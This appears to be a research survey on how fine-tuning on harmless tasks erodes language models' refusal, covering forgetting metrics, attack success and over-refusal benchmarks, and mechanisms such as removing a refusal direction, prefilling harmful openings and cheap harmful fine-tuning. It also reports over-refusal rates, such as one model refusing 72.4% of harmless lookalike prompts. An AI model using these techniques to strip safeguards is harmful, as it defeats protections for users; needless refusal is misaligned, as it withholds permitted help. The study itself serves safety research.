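# Safety loss in continually fine-tuned language models, and replay as a remedy

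## Continual fine-tuning and how its losses are measured

Continual fine-tuning trains one language model on a sequence of tasks, with each stage starting from the weights the previous stage produced. A company might train a general chat model on programming problems, some months later on medical questions, and later still on contracts. Each stage tends to improve the model on the new material and make it worse at something it could do before. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills forgetting. Further fine-tuning can also cause safety erosion, a rise in the model's compliance with harmful requests, even when every new training example is harmless. The usual remedy for both is replay, which mixes older examples into the new training data. Most of the evidence comes from preprints on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so claims about much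 larger commercial models need some caution.

### Why one model goes through many stages

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers then apply instruction tuning, which trains it further on example requests paired with good answers. Safety training is usually more fine-tuning of the same kind, often on judgments about which of two answers is better, and it teaches the model to recognise and decline harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this trained-in refusal from external filters that screen the model's inputs or outputs. Later fine-tuning leaves those filters unchanged but modifies the weights that refusal depends on.

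*TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls retraining from scratch on all the old and new data impractical because of the training cost and the difficulty of obtaining good data. People who download an open model usually don't have its original training data. Developers' needs also arise at different times. *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (Shihab, Afrin and Sharma, 2026) lists medical question answering, legal drafting and changing safety policies among the things a developer may want to add to a model already in use.

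Most of the studies discussed here make each update with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B (4,096 by r) and A (r by 4,096). The model then computes with W + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor and r is the rank. At rank 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, use rank 16 on four attention matrices in each layer. After every stage, they merge the addition into the model's weights and train a new one for the next task. Shihab and colleagues use rank 64.

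Models forget older tasks because each training step changes the weights to reduce the error on a batch of current examples. The older tasks depend on the same weights, but this error does not reflect any harm to them. Freezing the model would prevent all forgetting, but the model would then learn nothing, so every method has to balance retention (called stability in the literature) against the ability to learn (plasticity).

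Replay puts the older tasks back into the error signal. The developer keeps a replay buffer, a store of examples from earlier tasks or of behaviours worth keeping. The replay share is the fraction of training examples drawn from this buffer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado shuffle 500 stored examples into the 5,000 of each new task, a share of about 9%. Training can push the model towards the stored answers or towards an earlier model's output scores on the same examples. The developer can fix the replay share in advance or let a replay controller adjust it during training.

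### Four measures on one small table

A_i(k) is the model's score on task i after stage k, and T is the number of tasks. In the example below, which uses invented scores, the model learns mathematics, then code, then creative writing.

| Task | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mathematics | 70 | 74 | 55 |
| 2. Code | – | 80 | 71 |
| 3. Creative writing | – | – | 60 |

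Shihab and colleagues report four summaries of such a table.

**Average accuracy** is the mean of the last column, (1/T) Σ A_i(T). Here it is (55 + 71 + 60)/3 = 62. Despite the name, the scores need not be percentages of correct answers.

**New-task accuracy** measures how well the model did on each task just after training on it. It is the mean of the diagonal, (1/T) Σ A_i(i), which here is (70 + 80 + 60)/3 = 70.

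**Backward transfer** is the average change in score on earlier tasks from when the model learnt each one to the end of the sequence, (1/(T−1)) Σ (A_i(T) − A_i(i)), summed over all tasks but the last. Mathematics fell from 70 to 55 and code from 80 to 71, so backward transfer is (−15 − 9)/2 = −12. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, describe it as the influence that learning one task has on performance on an earlier one. It can be positive, as it was for mathematics just after the model learnt code. Researchers call a large negative value catastrophic forgetting.

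**Final forgetting** is the mean drop from each earlier task's best previous score, counting any task that did not drop as zero. Mathematics dropped by 19 from its best score of 74, reached after stage 2, and code dropped by 9. Final forgetting is therefore (19 + 9)/2 = 14, two points more than the average loss measured by backward transfer. It can never be smaller than the negative of backward transfer, because it measures drops from the best score and a gain on one task cannot offset a loss on another.

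Three of the four are tied together. Subtract new-task accuracy from average accuracy and what remains is (1/T) Σ (A_i(T) − A_i(i)). The term for the last task is zero, since its final score is also its first. The other terms add up to T−1 times backward transfer. Therefore

average accuracy = new-task accuracy + ((T−1)/T) × backward transfer.

In the example, average accuracy is 70 + (2/3)(−12) = 62. A second model that averaged only 62 when it first learnt each task, and then forgot nothing, would have the same average accuracy. Average accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a model learnt the tasks well and then forgot some of what it learnt, or learnt less and retained it.

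The identity is arithmetic, so it can be used to check published tables, and some fail the check. For a four-task sequence of chat, medicine, law and code, Shihab and colleagues give a new-task accuracy of 69.1 and a backward transfer of −8.4, which implies an average accuracy of 62.8. They report 63.4. Their main comparison averages over five sequences of three to five tasks. In it, eight of the eleven methods have a higher average accuracy than is possible given their new-task accuracy and backward transfer, assuming that no sequence had positive backward transfer. For example, InsCL, a replay method that chooses old data by the similarity of task instructions, is listed at 63.5, when the maximum possible is about 62.6. The largest discrepancy is 1.8 points, which is too large to come from rounding. These discrepancies are small compared with the difference of nearly 15 points between InsCL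 and no replay, but they make a one-point lead in this table weak evidence that one method is better than another.

The definition of backward transfer also varies. Shihab and colleagues divide by T−1, where T is the number of tasks, while Wang and colleagues divide by T. Dividing by T would change the example's −12 to −8 and remove the factor (T−1)/T from the identity.

The task sequences often come from TRACE, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built. It has eight datasets with 5,000 training examples each: school science questions, classification of central-bank statements, summaries of city council meetings, stance detection in Chinese, simplification of German news, completion of Python code, and two sets of arithmetic problems. *SAE-FD* (2026), a later continual-learning paper that uses TRACE, describes scoring that differs by task: classification and arithmetic require an exact match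 with the reference answer, science questions require only the correct first letter, and code completion earns partial credit for similar text. An average over TRACE therefore mixes scales. Under exact matching, a correct answer in the wrong format scores zero, so some of the measured forgetting may be a loss of formatting rather than skill.

Results on TRACE also show that the four measures miss losses in skills outside the training sequence. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, on all eight tasks in turn. Training every weight gave a final average of 48.7 and a backward transfer of −8.3. LoRA gave 12.7 and −45.7, so a small update can still cause heavy forgetting. Replay gave 55.5 and +2.6. They also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the sequence. The original model scored 26.1, the model trained on all its weights 3.5,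 the LoRA model 14.7, and the replay model 3.0. Replay preserved performance on the eight tasks but not on GSM8K, where the LoRA model kept more of its original skill despite its far worse results on the sequence.

Like those mathematics problems, refusal is seldom one of the tasks in the sequence, so a model can lose it while its task scores remain good. Wang and colleagues tested safety by having GPT-4 compare answers to 178 instructions about hate speech from before and after training. Most comparisons were ties, and they concluded that training had largely left safety unaffected. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used newer models, three of the TRACE tasks and a broader set of harmful requests. They found more harmful answers at the end of every sequence without replay. Because the two studies used different models, the choice of measure explains only part of the difference in their results,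 but judging mostly ties on one kind of harm is a coarse way to measure safety.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

The standard measure of harmful compliance is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which a judge labels the model's answer harmful. The name comes from red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, where an "attack" is a method of disguising or rewording a request. Studies of fine-tuning often state the requests plainly, without an attack, and ASR is then the rate at which the model complies with requests it should refuse.

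HarmBench is a common source of such requests. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only. The behaviours cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, misinformation, harassment, copyright violations, other illegal activities and general harm. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado drop the copyright items from the test portion, leaving 240 requests. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the answer a model may generate could shift ASR by up to 30% under the older practice of searching answers for set phrases, and they fixed the length at 512 tokens.

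A model can achieve a low ASR by refusing every request, so testers also measure the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that the model refuses. Suppose a tester gives two models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resemble them. The first model answers 8 of the harmful requests and refuses 10 of the harmless ones, so its ASR is 8% and its over-refusal rate is 10%. The second model refuses all 200, so its ASR is 0%, but its over-refusal rate is 100% and it is useless. A model that answered everything would have an ASR of 100% and an over-refusal rate of 0%.

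Two benchmarks supply the harmless requests. For XSTest, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions by hand. The questions cover ten types, including words with an innocent second meaning, figures of speech, and violence inside a game ("How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?"). Another 200 unsafe questions serve as contrasts. For example, a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) argue that XSTest is too easy for newer models, and they automated the writing of prompts for *OR-Bench*. One language model produced harmful requests and rewrote each into five harmless lookalikes, and three others removed by majority vote those that were still harmful. This gave 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, plus 600 toxic prompts as a control. A harder subset holds about 1,000 prompts that several of the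 strongest models had refused.

ASR and over-refusal need to be read together, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's tests, before any further fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an ASR of only 5.8% but refused 72.4% of their sample from the hard OR-Bench subset. Mistral-7B-Instruct refused 13.0% of the same prompts but had an ASR of 52.1%. Both models refused just 4.8% on XSTest, so an over-refusal rate means little without the name of its benchmark. The 72.4% figure also does not measure how often an ordinary user would meet a refusal, since Cui and colleagues chose the hard prompts because models had refused them. The tension between the two measures is general, though. Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to over-refuse more, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two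 rankings.

Some papers combine refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal into one score. Shihab and colleagues subtract a weighted over-refusal rate from the share of harmful requests refused. This penalizes models that also refuse harmless requests, but the result depends on the chosen weight.

### Automated judges

Röttger and colleagues had two annotators label the models' answers to each prompt by hand. Hand labelling is now the exception. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, 39 used trained classifiers, 35 used language models as judges, 14 searched for refusal phrases, and only 13 used human annotation. Some papers used more than one method.

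ASR depends on the judge used to measure it. Wan and colleagues scored the same answers with eight automated judges. On 520 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the HarmBench classifier flagged 1.9% as harmful and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 7.7%, while a human annotator flagged 5.0%. Over these answers and 520 more from an older Llama model, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 that the annotator labeled harmful and flagged 6 that the annotator did not. Many of its misses were fake news and fake reviews. The human labels come from one person, and the answers were responses to an attack that seldom worked, so the exact error rates may not hold for plain requests after fine-tuning. When one attack was far stronger than another, all eight judges gave the stronger one a higher ASR. It seems fair to trust large changes in ASR within a study that uses one judge throughout, and to ignore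 differences of a few points between studies with different judges.

Refusal is easier to label than harm. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measure over-refusal with WildGuard, an open moderation model that two papers have compared with human readers. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), WildGuard matches the human label on 96.3% of the answers on which the annotators agreed, compared with 90.0% for a search for refusal phrases. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that WildGuard agrees with a human majority vote 92.6% of the time. It counted 71 refusals there, while the humans counted 78, so over-refusal rates measured with WildGuard may be slightly low.

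## How harmless training data weakens refusal

A single stage of fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then gave them 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each answer for harm from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful request. Ten examples that contained nothing toxic but taught the model to put obedience first had much the same effect on both models. Refusal also weakened, though less, after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, including Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers.

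Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why harmless training data might weaken refusal. The model might forget its safety training, or helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict, so that further training in helpfulness alone makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the harmless case under tighter control. They used versions of Dolly and Alpaca without safety-related questions, each with 14,624 pairs, to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with LoRA. Each run lasted five epochs (passes through the data), and they repeated it with five random seeds. They tested the models on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. The share of requests fulfilled rose substantially for every pairing of model and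 dataset. It also varied considerably with the seed. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. A difference of a few points between two models, each trained only once, may therefore be due to chance.

Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but the links in their paper lead to base models, which have had only pretraining. If they used the base models, there was little refusal to lose, and some of the rise would come from learning to answer requests at all. The scoring also counts compliance rather than harm. For example, it marked a muddled remark about the economy as fulfilling a request for insults.

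In their most informative test, Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. Compliance with harmful requests rose far less than with the original answers, and on Dolly it fell after the first epoch. The process of fine-tuning therefore does little damage on its own. The model was still being trained to answer questions, which is some evidence against the idea that extra training in helpfulness is enough to weaken refusal. The explanations below differ on why answers the model didn't write do more damage.

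### Refusal in the first few tokens

Chat models refuse in a very uniform way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful requests. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when they forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model is trained on ordinary text, which contains many refusals, so it continues one naturally. Safety training can therefore succeed just by making the opening likely.

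One study compared chat models with their base models at each position of a harmful answer and found that their predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than further on. The difference was measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the chat model gives the next token v the probability p(v) and the base model gives it q(v), the divergence is Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)), summed over all possible tokens. It is zero when the models agree. Suppose the chat model opens with "I" 95% of the time and "Sure" 5% of the time, while the base model splits 20% to 80%. The divergence is then 0.95 ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.80), or about 1.34. If the models later split 60–40 and 55–45 between two tokens, it is only about 0.005.

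Safety training mainly protects the opening of an answer and leaves the rest poorly protected. When Qi and colleagues started the reply with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate (ASR) against the chat models rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. They trace the weakness to the training data, because people rarely write example answers that begin to help and then refuse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards or penalises answers the model itself generates, doesn't correct this, because a model that consistently opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening to penalise.

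Fine-tuning changes the model's predictions most on the first tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The error was largest on the first tokens, where the model strongly predicted a refusal. The gradient, which gives the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce the error fastest, was also largest there. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

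Those figures come from harmful data, so applying the explanation to harmless data is an extrapolation. It is a reasonable one, because helpful answers seldom begin "I cannot", and training on them could make such openings less likely in response to any request. How much safety training concentrates on the opening words also depends on the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), safety training in stages suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly in total as the standard method, and the effect persisted well past the opening. A model trained that way should depend less on its first words.

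### A direction for refusal

Refusal is also concentrated inside the model. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. The refusal direction is the difference between the average activations on harmful prompts and the average on harmless ones:

r = mean(h on harmful prompts) − mean(h on harmless prompts),

where h is the list of activations at a chosen layer and token. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), removed this direction from the activations at every layer and token. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the removal replaces h with h − (h·r̂)r̂. With only two numbers, h = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4): the component along r̂ disappears and the rest stays as it was. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then refused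 far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding r to the activations had the opposite effect and made the models refuse harmless instructions.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. According to the review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. Some attacks suppress refusal while the activations still indicate that the request is harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, and removing one direction left some refusal components in place.

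These experiments show that a small change inside a model can switch off much of its refusal without retraining. None of them involved fine-tuning on harmless data, but they make it less surprising that fine-tuning for another purpose sometimes has the same effect. The section on what replay trains on covers whether replay restores the direction.

### Drift in the weights

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a model's weights, which change only in training, unlike activations, which change with every prompt. They fine-tuned a chat model on answers to harmful requests and took the resulting change in its weights as a danger direction. They got a safety direction by further training the same model to prefer safe answers. To check both directions, they moved the weights along each one without any other training. Safety fell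 steadily along the danger direction and rose along the safety direction.

The researchers then trained the original model on harmless data and tracked how its weights moved. They measured the distance moved along a direction as (θₜ − θ₀)·V̂, where θ₀ is the starting weights, θₜ is the weights after t updates, and V̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. When they trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, the distance along the danger direction grew throughout training, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. The general pattern was the same for two other models and for the Alpaca data.

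Most of the safety loss came late in the drift. An automated safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 over the first six units of drift, then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed. This fits the idea of a safety basin, a region around the original weights within which refusal survives and beyond which it collapses. A developer who checks safety early in a run could therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

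The "danger direction" may not be specific to danger. Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained it by supervised training on requests and answers, which is also how they trained on Dolly and Alpaca. Any such training may move the weights partly the same way, whatever the answers contain. The safety direction came from a different training method, so the contrast between the two directions may partly reflect the methods. The lack of movement along the safety direction also doesn't prove that the original safety training stayed intact, because that direction represents the effect of additional safety training on a model that already refused.

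Their scoring method, SQSD (Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation), is better evidence that the direction carries information about harm. It estimates how one update on a single training example would change each weight matrix. Each change is scaled to length 1, so only its direction counts, and its projection on the safety direction is subtracted from its projection on the danger direction. The sum over all matrices is the example's risk score. Wang and colleagues (2026) drew five sets of 1,000 Dolly examples, ranging from the highest scores to the lowest, and trained a separate Qwen3-8B model on each. ASR was 71.3% after training on the riskiest set and 2.6% after training on the least risky. ASR fell at every step from the riskiest set to the safest in 10 of the 12 combinations of three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction. Scores from one model also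 carried over to larger ones (see the section on small and large models).

### Examples with large gradients

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, propose using the length of an example's gradient as a simpler guide to its risk. They compared three ways of choosing 3,000 of Dolly's 15,000 examples: those with the largest gradients, a random sample, and those closest to the median gradient length. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest gradients, 12.7% with the random sample and 5.8% with gradients closest to the median. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's ASR rose from 3.2% to 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9%, respectively.

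The examples with large gradients were often classification questions or questions with very short answers. A chat model tends to reply at length, so a one-word target is far from what it predicts. This may also explain why training on a model's own answers did so little harm in Fraser and colleagues' test. The model already predicts those answers fairly well, so they should produce small gradients.

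Bach and colleagues also suggest that examples with large gradients weaken refusal by pulling the model back towards its pretrained state, since it learned far more from pretraining text than from safety data. Consistent with this, Qwen's KL divergence from the pretrained model was lower after training on large-gradient examples than on moderate ones (0.14 against 0.18), and its divergence from the original chat model was higher (0.25 against 0.17). But when they compared gradients directly with the path back to the pretrained weights, the large ones matched it only slightly better, and only in the last layer, so the evidence that the model literally returns to its pretrained state is fairly weak.

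They turn the finding into a filter that runs on every batch during training:

1. Compute the model's error on each example and keep those within one standard deviation of the batch average, usually about 68%.
2. Compute the length of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Find the median length, and train on the examples nearest to it until they make up 20% of the original batch.

In a batch of 100, about 68 examples pass the first step and 20 reach training. The filter needs no safety data, but it increases computation by 51%. Qwen-2.5's average ASR across the stages of a four-task sequence was 36.7% with ordinary training, 31.1% with random samples and 10.2% with the filter. Most of the benefit therefore came from the choice of examples rather than from using fewer. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients lowered ASR a little further, to 8.4%, but also lowered the average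 task score by 0.8 points.

If the size of the gradients alone caused the damage, capping each gradient should help. Bach and colleagues tried this, but ASR fell only to 31.2%, so they conclude that the problem lies in particular examples. The test is less decisive than it looks because their optimiser, AdamW, already rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients, so a cap may have little effect on the actual steps.

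The SQSD experiments raise a harder problem for explanations based on gradient size. Wang and colleagues (2026) also ranked examples with an existing method for finding outlying gradients, and with a version of SQSD that keeps the size of each change. The table gives ASR for Qwen3-8B after training on each set, from the examples each method ranked riskiest to those it ranked safest.

| Ranking method and data | Set 1 (riskiest) | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 (safest) |
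|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD, Dolly | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| SQSD with size kept, Dolly | 13.1 | 31.6 | 41.3 | 16.9 | 0.6 |
| Gradient outliers, Dolly | 48.4 | 34.7 | 7.3 | 36.4 | 20.9 |
| Gradient outliers, Alpaca | 2.9 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 25.8 |

On Alpaca, the examples that the outlier method ranked safest did by far the most harm. Keeping gradient size also ruined SQSD's ranking, which Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute to short answers, since these tend to get high scores without always doing more damage. Bach and colleagues also found short answers among their examples with large gradients. The table suggests that gradient size is a rough stand-in for direction, and that a filter tuned on Dolly may work worse elsewhere. It doesn't refute the filter, because the two papers used different models and training settings, and the outlier method is not identical to ranking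 by gradient size.

### Similar data

A fourth explanation starts from the data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* describes two experiments, and they concern different kinds of similarity.

In one experiment, researchers sorted the Alpaca dataset into 20 groups according to Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations, then trained the model on 100 examples from a group that mostly asked for lists. Its harmfulness score rose from 0% to 56.3%. Training on 100 examples selected for their resemblance to harmful data raised the score to 40.7%, and training on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 75.0%. Harmless examples that closely resemble one another can cause much of the damage that harmful ones do, perhaps because the model fits one narrow pattern.

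The second experiment varied the safety training, so the researchers built their own chat models from base models. They chose 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples whose activations were either most or least similar to those of the later task data. After fine-tuning on the task, models trained on the more similar safety data had an attack success rate up to 10.33 points higher. The researchers suggest that safety training close to the new task covers too narrow a range, and that training on the task then overwrites it.

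Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) report a contrary result in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. Of the three instruction datasets they tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat, ORCA was the most similar to a public safety dataset, yet ASR was at most 0.19% after training on it, compared with 15.96% after Dolly and 18.46% after Alpaca. All three similarities were 0.013 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, and the public dataset is only a proxy for whatever safety data Meta used. Still, a developer could not safely choose training data by this kind of similarity alone.

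### What can hold together

Several of these explanations describe different parts of one process. When a Dolly question has a one-word answer, the chat model predicts a longer reply, so the error and the gradient are large, especially on the opening token. Repeated updates like this move the weights, and if refusal depends on a few opening words and a small part of the activations, a moderate movement could be enough to disable it. Each study measured one step of this process, mostly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the process as a whole is an inference.

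Two disagreements remain. The first is over gradients: Bach and colleagues predict damage from the size of an example's gradient, while SQSD discards the size and uses the direction. A decisive test would compare examples whose gradients have the same size but different directions. The second is that the prediction based on similarity to the safety data conflicts with ORCA, unless the measure of similarity is at fault. The explanations based on drift towards a harmful model and return towards the pretrained model can both be true, since either kind of model would answer harmful requests and the two directions may overlap.

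### Do better training settings prevent the loss?

Kim and colleagues argue that most of the reported damage comes from poor training settings. They trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate (the size of each step), the number of examples per update and the number of epochs. With the best settings, the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 4.62% instead of 15.96%. The model still learned from Dolly, as its score for following instructions rose from 4.46 out of 10 before tuning to 4.89.

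They again explain this with the safety basin. Large, noisy steps move the weights out of the basin, while small, steady ones can reach a good solution inside it. When they added random noise to the original weights, the model stopped refusing at a noise level that had only begun to reduce its general performance. ASR also tended to be higher in models whose weights had moved further.

Finding good settings takes many trial runs, so they propose averaging the weights over training instead. After each update, the running average becomes

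average ← η × (previous average) + (1 − η) × (current weights),

and the averaged model is the one they keep. ASR fell to 2.70% on Dolly and 3.08% on Alpaca, without any safety data. The formula cannot be the whole story, though. Kim and colleagues give η as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another. Even at 0.25, the original weights make up only 0.25¹⁰ of the average after ten updates, or about one part in a million. The average would then be almost the same as the latest weights, and could hardly be so much safer. Perhaps their code feeds the average back into training or keeps mixing in the original weights. Anyone who wants to use the method should check which.

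The tuned settings also protected other models and data less well.

| Model and training data | ASR, ordinary settings | ASR, tuned settings | ASR, weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 15.96 | 4.62 | 2.50–2.70 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 18.46 | 8.08 | 3.08 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | 63.46 | 13.27 | 3.08 |
| Phi-3, Dolly | 49.04 | 18.27 | 1.54 |

On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the tuned Llama model still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 48.85%, and averaging reduced this only to 37.25%. Tuning also lowered the model's score on harmless requests from the same collection from 80.48 to 74.76, which may mean more needless refusals. The headline figures of 16% and 5% come from a search for refusal phrases. The two-point gap between tuning and averaging on Dolly is small compared with the nine-point spread between seeds that Fraser and colleagues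 found on another benchmark.

A low learning rate did not preserve safety in every study. Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B using LoRA with a learning rate of 0.000005, and its safety score collapsed. That rate is a quarter of Kim and colleagues' standard 0.00002, and LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full training. The run had ten epochs of 5,000 examples in batches of eight, or 6,250 updates, so many small changes could add up. A low learning rate therefore seems to slow the drift without stopping it, and the length of the run also matters.

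Fine-tuning does not have to weaken refusal much. ORCA caused almost no loss, the lowest-risk SQSD sets caused little, and training on a model's own answers was nearly harmless. But developers usually fine-tune to get answers the model would not already give, and training on ordinary data of that kind weakened refusal somewhat in most of these tests, even with well-chosen settings. A loss of a few points may be tolerable after one stage, but the next stage starts from the weakened model.

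## How the loss builds up over a sequence of tasks

When a developer fine-tunes one model on several harmless tasks in turn, refusal usually ends up weaker than after the first task alone. The loss is uneven, and a later stage sometimes reverses part of it. The most detailed evidence comes from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, who trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three TRACE tasks (completing Python code, summarising German news and answering school science questions). They ran all six possible orders without replay or any other protection, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 240 HarmBench requests after each stage. Mistral's ASR rose from 52.1% before training to an average of 68.7% at the end of the six sequences, and Llama's rose from 5.8% to an average of 33.5%.

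### Three tasks in six orders

The table gives ASR in percent after each stage. Mistral started at 52.1 and Llama at 5.8.

| Order of tasks | Mistral, stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Llama, stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, German, science | 59.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Science, German, code | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| German, code, science | 68.3 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
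| Code, science, German | 59.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| German, science, code | 68.3 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| Science, code, German | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |

By the end of each of the twelve sequences, ASR had risen 5.8 to 46.2 points above the original model's. Safety also declined on three other sets of harmful requests. On JailbreakBench, for example, Llama's average ASR rose from 3.0% to 25.3%.

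The models also refused fewer harmless requests. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 72.4% before training to 12.3% afterwards, and Mistral's fell from 13.0% to 4.0%. Training therefore weakened refusal in general, which for Llama was partly an improvement.

ASR rose in 14 of the 24 second and third stages in the table, fell in 8 and did not change in 2. Some of the falls amount to two or three requests out of 240 and may mean nothing. The three largest falls, of 15.0, 14.2 and 8.7 points, all came when code was the last task.

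Chance is unlikely to explain differences that large. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order (code, then German, then science) with three random seeds, final ASR had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.5 on Llama. With a second seed on Mistral, sequences ending in science again had the highest average ASR (74.8%), followed by those ending in German (70.6%) and code (66.9%). They compared orders on Llama with only one seed.

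Safety can erode even when every stage trains on the same task. In another test, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained on them as three stages. ASR rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama. Two of the sequences above open with a single code stage that had the same number of examples and the same total number of updates (936). That stage raised ASR by 7.1 points on Mistral and 24.6 on Llama. Splitting the training into stages thus seems to have increased the safety loss on Mistral and made little difference on Llama. With one seed per model, this is only weak evidence that restarting training itself reduces safety.

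The amount of safety lost also depends on the model. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-9B on the tasks in the same six orders, its ASR rose from 2.1% to an average of only 8.5% (range 5.8% to 15.4%). In Bach and colleagues' four-task sequence, Qwen2.5-7B had an average ASR of 36.7%, while the newer and smaller Qwen3-4B reached only 16.6%.

### The effect of order

Each task appears twice in each position across the six orders, so the positions can be compared on the same mix of tasks. The next table gives the average ASR just after training on each task, by the task's position in the sequence.

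| Task just finished | Mistral, first | Second | Third | Llama, first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 59.2 | 64.4 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
| German | 68.3 | 72.7 | 68.1 | 28.7 | 26.3 | 30.8 |
| Science | 65.4 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 10.4 | 36.7 | 47.7 |
| Average | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.7 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 |

Most of the safety loss came in the first stage, which accounts for about 73% of the total rise on Mistral and 63% on Llama. Mistral's average did not rise in the third stage.

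Order mattered by far the most for the science questions. Llama's ASR after training on them was 10.4% when they came first and averaged 47.7% when they came last. For code, ASR was lower when the task came last (22.1%) than when it came first (30.4%). Science did the least damage to Llama of the three tasks when trained on alone, but it was the worst task to finish with.

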